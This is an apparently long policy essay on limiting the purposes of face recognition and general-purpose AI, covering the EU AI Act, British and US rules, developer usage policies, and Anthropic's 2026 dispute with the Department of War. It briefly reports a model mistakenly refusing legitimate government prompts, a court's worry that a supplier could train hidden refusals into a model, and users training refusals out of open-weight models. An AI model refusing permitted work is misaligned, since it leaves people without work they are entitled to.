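The European Union took the decision about purposes away from the police. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned them from using live remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for three kinds of search:

- finding victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing people
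- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, the police may run such searches only if their country has passed its own law allowing them, and a country may allow fewer than the Act does or none. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the particular person they are seeking. They must also limit the search in time and place.

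Before a search, the police complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. This describes how and for how long they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm might follow and how people will supervise it. A judge or an independent authority must then authorise each use, after seeing objective evidence that it is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency the police may start without authorisation, but they must apply for it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data.

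Attending a lawful protest isn't a listed crime, so the police couldn't lawfully run a live search for people who had attended one, however accurate their software was.

The AI Act's ban has an important gap because it covers only live searches, and police who identify people from recordings face looser rules. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended a banned one. Critics argued that this broke the AI Act, but that depended partly on whether police matched the faces quickly enough for the search to count as live. A delay in matching is unlikely to reassure people who stay away from a march for fear of being identified.

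Britain is outside the EU, so its police don't have to follow these rules. Some groups that responded to the government's consultation on a new face recognition law wanted comparably strict rules. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* argued for banning the technology in most cases. The civil liberties group Liberty complained that police had put children on watchlists. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) instead supported police use that is lawful, proportionate and transparent.

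### Council votes in American cities

Ordinances in more than twenty American cities and counties require elected representatives to approve surveillance tools before the police buy or use them. The American Civil Liberties Union has promoted these ordinances since 2016. The police typically publish a report on what a tool does and costs, and a policy on who may use it and for what purposes. The public can comment, and the council votes. Many ordinances also require a yearly report on how the police used the tool.

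A council can consider factors that a laboratory or court normally would not. Its members may reject a tool they consider lawful and accurate because they think the money would be better spent on streetlights, or because residents don't want it.

Evidence from individual cities, rather than a national count, suggests that councils approve most police requests for surveillance technology. In 2023, San Diego's council approved cameras and number-plate readers on streetlights, although its own privacy advisory board had recommended against them. The council later narrowed the city's surveillance ordinance. San Francisco's voters weakened their city's ordinance in March 2024 by letting the police use a new surveillance tool for up to a year before submitting a policy on it for approval.

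Council votes could influence the police even if the approval rate were high. The police may not ask for things they expect a council to reject, and they may write a narrower policy because they know councillors will read it.

Councils have been more willing to ban a whole technology than to refuse a particular request to use it. San Francisco banned its agencies from using face recognition in 2019, and Oakland, Boston and other cities followed. A ban doesn't require anyone to find fault with a request from a police chief who says the technology will catch a particular murderer.

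New Orleans banned face recognition in 2020, then allowed it again in 2022 for investigating violent crimes. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that the city's police had received automatic alerts from a private network of face recognition cameras for two years, and had left the resulting arrests out of their required reports to the city council. The council had considered the purpose and set a limit, but it had no independent way to find out that the police were ignoring that limit.

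### The British plan of November 2026

On 4 November 2026, the British government promised a law that would give police and other public bodies specific powers to use face recognition, set obligations for its use, and create a single oversight body (Home Office, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, 2026).

The consultation drew 13,845 submissions. According to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*, many respondents wanted the police to use the technology only when they could show a need for it and less intrusive methods would fail. The government agreed that use must be necessary, proportionate and justified.

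It didn't agree to limit the cameras to serious crime. Under the plan, a force will have to weigh the seriousness of the crime, the scale and nature of the deployment, and the deployment's effect on individual rights. The law will require a justification "according to specific criteria", and detailed guidance will follow.

A rule limited to serious offences would stop the police from using face recognition to look for a missing child who is not the victim of a crime, so there is good reason not to rely on seriousness alone. The EU's Act handles that case by listing the search for missing people as a permitted purpose. If every factor can instead be weighed against the others, a force that wants to deploy can usually find a benefit large enough to justify it.

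The government has also promised that use will be "intelligence led". The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) explains that this means police will use the cameras only when officers believe wanted people could be present in an area, a condition that central London meets every day.

One of the successes in the same announcement fits the proposed rule badly. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or notification rules. The announcement contains no indication that the other 79 had done anything wrong that day. Checking on sex offenders in a crowd full of families may be justified, but it serves a different purpose from finding wanted people, and the announcement doesn't mention the difference.

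The testing requirement is much more definite. Police will have to show evidence from independent tests that their technology doesn't discriminate by age, gender or race. The Home Office says the algorithm in its government-funded vans has already been independently tested, so the vans may meet this requirement before Parliament has seen the criteria for justifying a deployment.

Evidence about benefits is weaker. The Home Office credits fixed cameras in Croydon with 173 arrests in six months and reports that crime there fell by 10.5 per cent on the previous year. Without a comparison with similar areas, nobody can say how much of the fall the cameras caused. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the government has also acknowledged keeping no central record of arrests or convictions from live face recognition. A minister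 weighing benefits against intrusion across the country would therefore lack national figures on the benefits.

The Home Office says the new oversight body can pursue enforcement action in "extreme cases" where a force doesn't comply with the regulations, and that a court might then issue an injunction. This is narrower than the power to pause deployments that Biometric Update describes. The body would have to persuade a judge that the force had broken a rule, and could not stop a deployment merely because it thought the purpose was bad.

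William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but listed what it left out. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks what the measures of necessity and proportionality will look like, which duties will be in the Act itself and whether the new body will have enough resources. He also asks who will judge the "efficacy and acceptability" of individual applications. The government has answered the part about bias but has not yet said who will decide on acceptability.

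Big Brother Watch was harsher, saying that codes of practice offer "little legal accountability if breached". This criticism may be premature, since the government has published only high-level proposals and the Police Reform Bill should contain more. Meanwhile, the number of cameras is growing, and the government has already spent £11 million to triple the number of vans.

### From deportation orders to overstayed visas

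The Home Office has widened its own use of face recognition. Its February 2026 policy covered the narrow purposes of the Holyhead trials, but a new version, published on 8 October, covers what officials call general immigration enforcement.

| | February 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may be on the watchlist | People returning in breach of a deportation order or wanted on a warrant for an immigration-related crime | Potentially also people who overstayed a visa, entered without permission or broke their conditions |
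| Where the cameras may go | Specified ports | Also transport hubs, travel routes and events |
| Who authorises a deployment | An official of at least Grade 7 | An official of at least Grade 7 |
| Match threshold | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The threshold of 0.64 comes from police testing of NEC's software. Biometric Update's *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* quotes the new policy, under which Immigration Enforcement "will continue to use" that threshold after considering that report and its experience of working with police.

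Nothing is technically wrong with that, since a new purpose doesn't change how well the software matches faces. The Home Office can therefore extend the list of people the cameras may be used to find as far as it likes without anyone having to produce a new accuracy figure. A new location could be a reason to test again, because a station concourse, for example, may have worse light than a ferry terminal.

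The February policy allowed for this. It said that the people sought for law enforcement purposes were "currently" those with deportation orders or warrants, and that the document would be updated to reflect changes in "accepted use".

Officials can treat many of the newly covered breaches as civil matters, so a person could go on a watchlist even if no one suspects them of a crime. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports that the policing minister thinks an unpaid parking fine wouldn't justify using the cameras. Overstaying a visa is more serious than an unpaid fine, but the government hasn't explained how serious a breach between the two must be to justify using them.

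The Home Office defends the wider purpose by arguing that the cameras would help it locate undocumented people and resolve their cases with less disruption than repeated visits to homes and workplaces. A raid on a restaurant kitchen frightens everyone in it, including people with every right to be there, while walking past a camera is not frightening. If the cameras replaced such raids, they might well be the less intrusive measure.

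However, the government doesn't appear to be planning a replacement. IBTimes UK, citing the Guardian, reports that the Home Secretary has doubled the immigration enforcement budget and increased its workforce by 60 per cent to carry out tens of thousands more raids, arrests and deportations. In that case, the cameras would add to the intrusion.

The rest of the Holyhead analysis changes too. People with deportation orders had a particular reason to pass through a port, but people who have overstayed a visa could be anywhere, so a camera at a station mostly scans commuters in the hope that one of them is on the list. The new policy keeps the usual guideline of 1 false alert in 1,000, so a camera scanning 100,000 passengers a day could wrongly flag 100 of them. Those passengers might also struggle to show that the alert was wrong. Thompson says his bank cards and passport weren't enough to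 convince the police that their system had made a mistake.

The watchlist may also be wrong. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, points to earlier errors in the Home Office's electronic visa records and warns that officers could stop people because of them. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) quotes her call for openness about how the department corrects such errors. If a record wrongly shows that a woman's visa has expired, the cameras can lead officers to her even though she has done nothing wrong, and an accuracy test would count the match as a success because the cameras identified her correctly.

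The new policy contains safeguards. It excludes people under 18 from watchlists, according to Eastern Eye's *UK immigration crackdown*. *UK Authorises Live Facial Recognition to Track Immigration Offenders* (2026) reports that the policy also rules out general surveillance and forbids officers to reuse a watchlist without new written authorisation. Officers must decide for themselves whether to act.

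External oversight is weaker than the policy implies. The policy names the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner as an external overseer, but Webster told Liberty Investigates that nobody had consulted him and that immigration use falls outside his remit. The legal basis is also thin, because Immigration Enforcement's *IE LFR Legal Mandate* relies on implied powers from the Immigration Act 1971, which Parliament passed decades before live facial recognition existed.

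Even the EU's ban might not stop a scheme like this, because it applies only to law enforcement, which the AI Act defines in terms of criminal offences and penalties. A search for people who have broken civil immigration rules would probably fall under general data protection law instead. JUSTICE (2026), a legal reform charity, wants Britain's law to avoid that problem by covering every public body that does law enforcement work, including the tax and benefits authorities.

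### Who is in a position to refuse

Immigration Enforcement's policy, as written, covers almost everything that a review of purpose should include. It requires a lawful purpose, a watchlist tied to a particular objective and place, a time limit, and a written assessment of necessity and proportionality.

The department that wants the deployments also chose the purposes, compiles the lists and signs the authorisations. To refuse a deployment, a Grade 7 (a middle manager in the civil service) would have to tell colleagues in the middle of a government crackdown that their plan was disproportionate. Some managers would do it, but a system shouldn't depend on finding them. The Holyhead records cover deployments that went ahead, so outsiders can't tell whether an official has ever turned one down.

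Similarly, the Essex Police officer who authorises deployments also wrote the force's equality assessment. In both organisations, the review consists mostly of filling in a form.

A data protection assessment can still stop a deployment. Merseyside Police has held off from using face recognition because it still has about 300,000 custody photographs that it should already have deleted, a figure that emerged from a data protection assessment of whether to adopt a phone-based version. But the force had run into a definite rule about how long it may keep photographs. When officials must instead decide whether a benefit outweighs an intrusion, nothing they record obliges them to refuse.

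Statutory lists of purposes work more like the rule on photographs. A French or German police chief who wants to scan a station for shoplifters cannot justify this by arguing that the benefits are large. Legislatures can add purposes to a list, as Hungary's did, but they have to do it openly and before the search takes place. The Home Office, by contrast, widened its purposes by publishing version 2.3 of a policy document.

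The regulator that the British government has promised will be able to seek an injunction only against a force that has broken the rules, so the wording of those rules matters. If the new code says that deployments must be proportionate, a force can answer almost any complaint by producing its own assessment. If the code instead lists the people police may look for, the regulator only needs to compare that list with the watchlist.

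## Use restrictions on general-purpose models and their enforcement

A regulator can compare a police watchlist with a legal list of permitted targets because face recognition cameras do one job. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to check. A police force could use the same model to summarise witness statements and to identify the organisers of a protest from public posts.

Any review of purposes therefore has to examine who uses a model and what they use it for. Developers do this mainly through acceptable-use policies, which can forbid a use no matter how well the model performs it. A policy's effect depends on enforcement, and the hardest cases have involved governments.

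### What acceptable-use policies contain

Klyman's survey, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), found 127 distinct restrictions in the policies of 30 developers. The policies list types of content that users may not generate and fields in which they may not use the model. Developers make the policies binding by including them in their terms of service or, for downloadable models, in the copyright licence. Klyman found that developers alone decided what was acceptable and rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies.

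A customer who breaks the policy therefore breaches their contract with the developer. If an interior ministry used a model to build a watchlist of protesters, the developer could close the ministry's account. A protester on the list would normally have no right to enforce the policy, because she isn't a party to the contract.

The late 2026 version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids some uses outright and allows others under conditions. Customers may not use Claude to suggest whom the police should arrest. They may use it to recommend the outcome of an asylum claim, but only if a qualified person reviews the recommendation and can change it, and the applicant knows AI was involved.

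The policy doesn't exclude whole industries. *Updating our Usage Policy*, an earlier Anthropic announcement, gave call-centre support and document summarisation as examples of work that law enforcement could do with the company's products. Purpose-level review is supposed to make this kind of distinction, accepting a police force as a customer for some tasks but not others.

### Surveillance clauses and government exceptions

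All four developers in the table restrict surveillance, but in different ways. Google's entry describes its December 2024 policy, and Meta's describes the policy for its downloadable Llama models.

| Developer | Watching people | Biometric identification | Government customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No tracking without consent, whether live or from stored data | No face recognition | May agree different limits by contract |
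| OpenAI | No monitoring or profiling from private information without authorisation | No face databases without consent, no live identification in public | Need approval for national security, police or intelligence work |
| Google | No tracking or monitoring without consent | No use of biometrics without legally required consent | No separate rule, but exceptions possible where public benefit outweighs harm |
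| Meta | No collecting or inferring sensitive information without a legal right | Same rule covers information about identity | No military use or espionage, except by US national security agencies and approved allies |

Anthropic's clause is the strictest. It covers people's movements, online activities and associations, and it applies to the analysis of data collected earlier. It would therefore still apply if the ministry worked from old posts, which the EU's ban on live face recognition doesn't cover. Separate guidance, Anthropic's *Using agents according to our Usage Policy* (2026), forbids customers from having an AI agent use face recognition software or websites. This is sensible because a language model that is bad at matching faces could still operate a program that does it well.

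OpenAI's policy also bars predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from their traits or a profile, according to ConductAtlas's record. Google's rule on biometrics and Meta's on personal information are less restrictive, since a ministry with legal authority to collect the data could comply with both.

Anthropic's ban on surveillance has frustrated some customers, including the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, which cites a report by Semafor.

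Anthropic may relax its use restrictions for a government customer if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. OpenAI requires its own review and approval before anyone uses its services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence. A late-2025 copy of its *Usage policies* didn't mention law enforcement in that clause, so OpenAI has since widened the requirement.

An approval process of this kind comes closer than any capability test to reviewing the purpose a model will serve, because someone at the company has to ask what the customer wants it for. But outsiders don't normally see the requests or the answers, so they can't tell from the public policy what a particular agency has agreed to.

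### From customer checks to closed accounts

Enforcement can begin before a customer sends a prompt. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that since July 2026 Anthropic has been able to require an identity document and a selfie from some users and collect their facial geometry data. This establishes who the customer is but not whom they work for, so a consultant with a valid passport may still be using the model for a government ministry.

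Developers also train models to refuse. Klyman describes how they remove unwanted material from the training data and use people's ratings of answers to discourage responses that would break the policy. But refusals are an imprecise way to judge a user's purpose. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a dispute over military use. A model might well answer a request to sort 5,000 posts by who seems to be organising an event, because a sociologist could ask for the same thing.

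The next enforcement tool is the classifier, a separate program that scans prompts and answers for signs of misuse. Like a police face recognition camera, it misses some true cases and wrongly flags some innocent ones. To take invented figures, suppose a developer handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are surveillance work, and its classifier catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. It would raise 90 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones. A developer could not sensibly close accounts on the basis of these flags alone, so staff have to look at what an account has done over time.

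If a review suggests a violation, Anthropic may warn the user, slow or limit their access, suspend them or close the account. Under its policy, being blocked doesn't by itself mean the user broke the rules, which is reasonable given that some flags are false.

Developers publish some of their enforcement cases in threat reports. In February 2025, OpenAI described accounts, probably from China, that had used ChatGPT to debug and promote a tool for monitoring social media posts about protests in the West. In October 2025, it reported on a user who wanted help with a proposal for tracking Uyghurs by comparing travel bookings with police records. OpenAI said then that it had disrupted more than 40 networks for all kinds of abuse since early 2024.

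OpenAI closed these accounts because of what the users were trying to do, regardless of how well the tools would have worked. But developers decide what to look for, count their own cases and choose which to publish, so forty networks could be most of the abuse or very little of it. Neither surveillance case required OpenAI to act against a government with which it had a contract.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

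Microsoft did act against a government customer. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. In May, Microsoft had finished a review that found no evidence that the Israeli military used its technology to harm people in Gaza, though the company conceded that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers. On 15 August it announced another review, with the law firm Covington & Burling.

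On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the reviewers had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including information about the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions and services for a unit within the ministry. Smith did not suggest that the storage or the AI had worked badly, but explained that "we do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians", a rule he said the company had applied in every country.

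The reviewers reached their finding without opening the customer's files, because Microsoft's privacy commitments didn't allow it. They used Microsoft's own business records instead, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. A cloud company can evidently enforce a use restriction even when it can't observe the use directly.

However, Microsoft acted only after journalists published the story, and Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft couldn't get. The Guardian later reported that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and that sources expected it to go to Amazon's cloud. If that is right, Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance without stopping it. Microsoft also kept Israel as a customer for cybersecurity services.

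### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, quarrelled with Anthropic in 2026 over limits on the use of Claude that the department had accepted for two years. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the terms for defence work eventually allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Under those terms, Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

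In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic defended its limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance on different grounds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might do. That objection might not apply to a more reliable model. On surveillance, he was partly worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, but he also argued that AI allowed surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", a problem that a more capable model would make worse.

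Nobody in these talks disputed that Claude performed well. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential.

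Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Department six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even outside defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

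### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Department had relied on two laws. The dates for the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
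| First ruling | Blocked the measures, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Mostly for Anthropic, 27 August | For the Department by 2 to 1, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the definition of a supply chain risk, which is an adversary who may sabotage a system. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The ruling doesn't oblige the Department to buy from Anthropic.

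The D.C. Circuit's majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions but held that the other law didn't require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the Department considered authorised. Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but the law concerned "what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she thought the law didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

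The majority was right that good intentions don't help a commander whose software refuses a task halfway through an operation, but any supplier could train a hidden refusal into its model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That is equally true of the technology Anthropic's rivals sell. Anthropic stood out mainly because it had said openly which uses it wanted to prevent. If that counts against a supplier, others have a reason not to disclose the uses they want to prevent.

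Seventeen former national security officials warned in a court brief that companies can't keep their safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the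 full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Unless the court changes the result, the Department can continue to remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. The D.C. ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

### What OpenAI agreed to

Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI named three "red lines" in its statement on the agreement: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit systems. The first two are close to the limits for which the Department had just punished Anthropic.

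The most likely explanation for the difference is that OpenAI's contract defined its limits largely by existing law. Under the wording TechYes quotes, the handling of private information for intelligence work will comply with the Fourth Amendment, the surveillance statutes and the Department's own directives, so the Department could do whatever those rules permit.

The rules have allowed US agencies to buy people's location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine these records with public posts to reconstruct much of a person's life. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* argues that OpenAI's contract left such gaps, and that the main restraint on autonomous weapons is a vague departmental directive. After criticism, OpenAI announced additional wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. This narrowed the gap, but a search that gathers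 Americans' data incidentally might not count as intentional.

OpenAI also planned to run the models from the cloud with its own safety systems, and it criticised rivals that relied mainly on usage policies. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater". OpenAI's criticism was still fair, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits on the Department.

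### Uses that the developer can't see

Judge Lin described Anthropic's restrictions on defence work as "purely contractual". Anthropic can't read the Department's prompts or change a model after delivery. The government version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores either, so it might never have known if officials had used Claude for mass surveillance.

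A customer can also get access to a model through another company. In 2023, OpenAI's terms forbade military use, but the Pentagon had access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure service, which had different policies, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*.

Even so, a contract can restrain a customer who intends to honor it. The Department spent months trying to get two clauses removed, which suggests that its officials did not plan to ignore them, though they may also have objected on principle. A large agency has lawyers who read its contracts and staff who might report a breach. This kind of enforcement is slow and depends on luck, as Microsoft's case showed.

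A developer could instead train the model to refuse certain uses before delivering it, and those refusals would still work on a classified network. But the D.C. Circuit's majority treated the ability to train in refusals as a reason to distrust the supplier. Under its ruling, a developer could be excluded over one of the few safeguards that work when it can't see how its model is used.

These measures do little to restrict the use of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The developer has no account to close, and a skilled user can train the refusals away. OpenAI's investigators believed that the protest-monitoring tool they reported in February 2025 ran on a version of Meta's Llama. OpenAI could close the accounts used to debug the tool, but no company could switch off the copy of Llama. For people who run their own copy of a model, a legal ban on the prohibited use is the only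 restriction likely to matter, and it depends on a government willing to enforce it.

### Sellers who judge their own customers

A developer loses revenue when it refuses a customer's intended use. Like the Home Office with its cameras, it has a reason to allow the use it is judging, and it can write an exception if it thinks one is justified.

The seller also chooses whom its restrictions protect. Anthropic's limit covered mass surveillance of Americans, and its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, so the limit would have given a French protester little protection. Microsoft's stated rule applies to civilians in any country.

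Companies sometimes resist commercial pressure. Anthropic gave up a large customer, and it feared that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. But OpenAI's agreement within hours shows that one company's refusal may change little for the people who might be watched.

A SiliconANGLE commentary (2025) on Anthropic's earlier surveillance restrictions described such companies as "filling a governance vacuum". That is the best defence of letting a seller judge whether a use is acceptable. If the seller doesn't ask what an agency wants a model for, perhaps nobody outside the agency will. The seller is biased, but a biased reviewer who sometimes refuses is better than none, as long as people don't treat its approval as proof that a use is acceptable.

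### The objection from democratic authority

Government officials object that a company should not overrule a lawful decision by an elected government. After the D.C. Circuit's order in April, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that military authority belonged to the president and the Department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reports. If Amodei's company can rule out a lawful military operation, it is making part of the country's defence policy, although voters did not elect its leaders and cannot remove them as they can a president.

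But a company that declines to sell doesn't overrule anyone, because the government can buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. Thayer (2026) sides with the Department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, but accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical technology that "reserves control over lawful military uses".

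That complaint would be strong against a supplier who wanted a say in operations. Michael claimed that Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time for permission to exceed a limit. No commander should have to wait for a software company's approval during an attack, and if Anthropic did propose such a rule, the Department was right to reject it. However, Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policies. Rejecting bad terms also doesn't require banning every military contractor from doing unrelated business with the supplier.

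Being lawful gives a use less democratic authority than the objection implies. A use may be lawful because elected representatives considered and approved it, or because it wasn't practical when they wrote the law. For example, profiling millions of people individually from their posts and movements used to take more staff than any agency had. The Department can also rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons without a vote in Congress. A company that refuses a use of this kind may therefore not be contradicting any decision by legislators.

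The objection gets stronger as the number of suppliers falls. Hegseth could turn to other vendors, but if every company with a capable enough model imposed the same limits, together they would have something close to a veto over the military's use of a technology it couldn't easily build itself. Congress would then have good reason to settle the question by forbidding the disputed uses for everyone or requiring companies to supply models for them.

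## Ways to combine capability testing with review of purpose

Even if Congress settled the disputed military uses, it couldn't write a rule for every new reason a customer might have for wanting a model, so someone has to decide many requests individually. There are four main ways to do this.

| Design | Who decides | On what evidence | What a refusal means | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
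| Export licence | A government authority | The contract, the customer and the stated end use | The sale abroad is illegal | Long used for surveillance goods; applied to two AI models for 18 days |
| Approval by intended use | A regulator, plus a reviewer for each high-risk deployment | The maker's tests and statement of intended use | Nobody may sell the product for that use | Long used for drugs and devices; only a proposal for face recognition |
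| Graded access | The developer, sometimes with the government | Identity, security controls and a description of the work | The applicant keeps the ordinary version | In use for cyber work |
| Behavioural licence | The user, until someone sues | None in advance | The user loses the legal right to use the model but keeps the copy | Widely adopted; enforcement largely untested |

### Export licences

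The EU controls exports of "dual-use" products, which have both civil and military uses, under a regulation it rewrote in 2021. The regulation has special rules for cyber-surveillance items, which are products specially designed to covertly monitor people through their data and communications. Some of these, such as equipment for intercepting mobile phone calls, are on a control list and need a licence to leave the EU.

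For items that aren't on the list, the customer's plans determine whether the exporter needs a licence. The exporter needs one if its national authority warns that the customer may use the item for internal repression or serious human rights violations. If the exporter discovers such a plan through its own checks, it must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. An exporter could therefore sell monitoring software to a foreign phone company without a licence but need one to sell the same software to a secret police force.

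If the authority refuses, other EU countries must consult it before approving essentially the same sale. This makes it harder for an exporter to get approval from a more lenient government.

The rules give protesters inside the EU less protection, because a German company that sells to a German police force isn't exporting anything. A general-purpose model would probably fall outside the definition too, since nobody designed it specially for covert surveillance. According to European Commission guidelines from 2024, even face recognition isn't automatically covered, because people also use it to prove who they are.

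Governments have enforced export rules of this kind, though slowly. In 2023, prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of the spyware company FinFisher with supplying surveillance software to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence. The charges came years after the alleged sale.

The US government took a much blunter approach on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the order relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet applied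 regardless of the customer's country or end use. Anthropic would have needed a licence even to let a Canadian nurse use the models for help with a spreadsheet.

On 26 June, the Department exempted a group of "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the requirement for both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. It isn't clear that the order was lawful. Mayer Brown notes that the Department had long advised companies that remote access to cloud software wasn't an export, and that a bill in Congress would give the Department the power it seemed to assume it already had.

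The episode shows that a government can cut off a hosted model within days. It is poor evidence for end-use licensing, though, because the order didn't depend on anybody's end use.

### Approval for an intended use

*Facial Recognition Technologies in the Wild* (Learned-Miller, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020) proposed a US federal office that would regulate face recognition much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs and medical devices. A manufacturer would have to list prohibited uses and state who may use its system, on whom, where, under what conditions and to support which decisions.

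The office would then put each type of use into a risk category. Software for sorting family photographs would be low risk, and software for matching a suspect against a felony database would be high risk. High-risk systems would need approval at two levels. The office might approve a system for shops in general, but someone would still have to review its deployment in each shop, as a doctor decides whether an approved drug suits a particular patient.

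Learned-Miller and colleagues give the example of a pharmacy kiosk that photographs customers who opt in, looks for facial signs of an overactive thyroid and emails their doctor if the risk seems high. If the pharmacy started using the kiosk to look for shoplifters, that would be what they call an invalid deployment, however accurate the kiosk was.

Learned-Miller and colleagues suggest making it illegal to use face recognition outside its intended use. The equivalent in medicine, off-label use, is usually legal in the United States and very common. By one estimate, about a fifth of American prescriptions for common drugs in 2001 were off-label.

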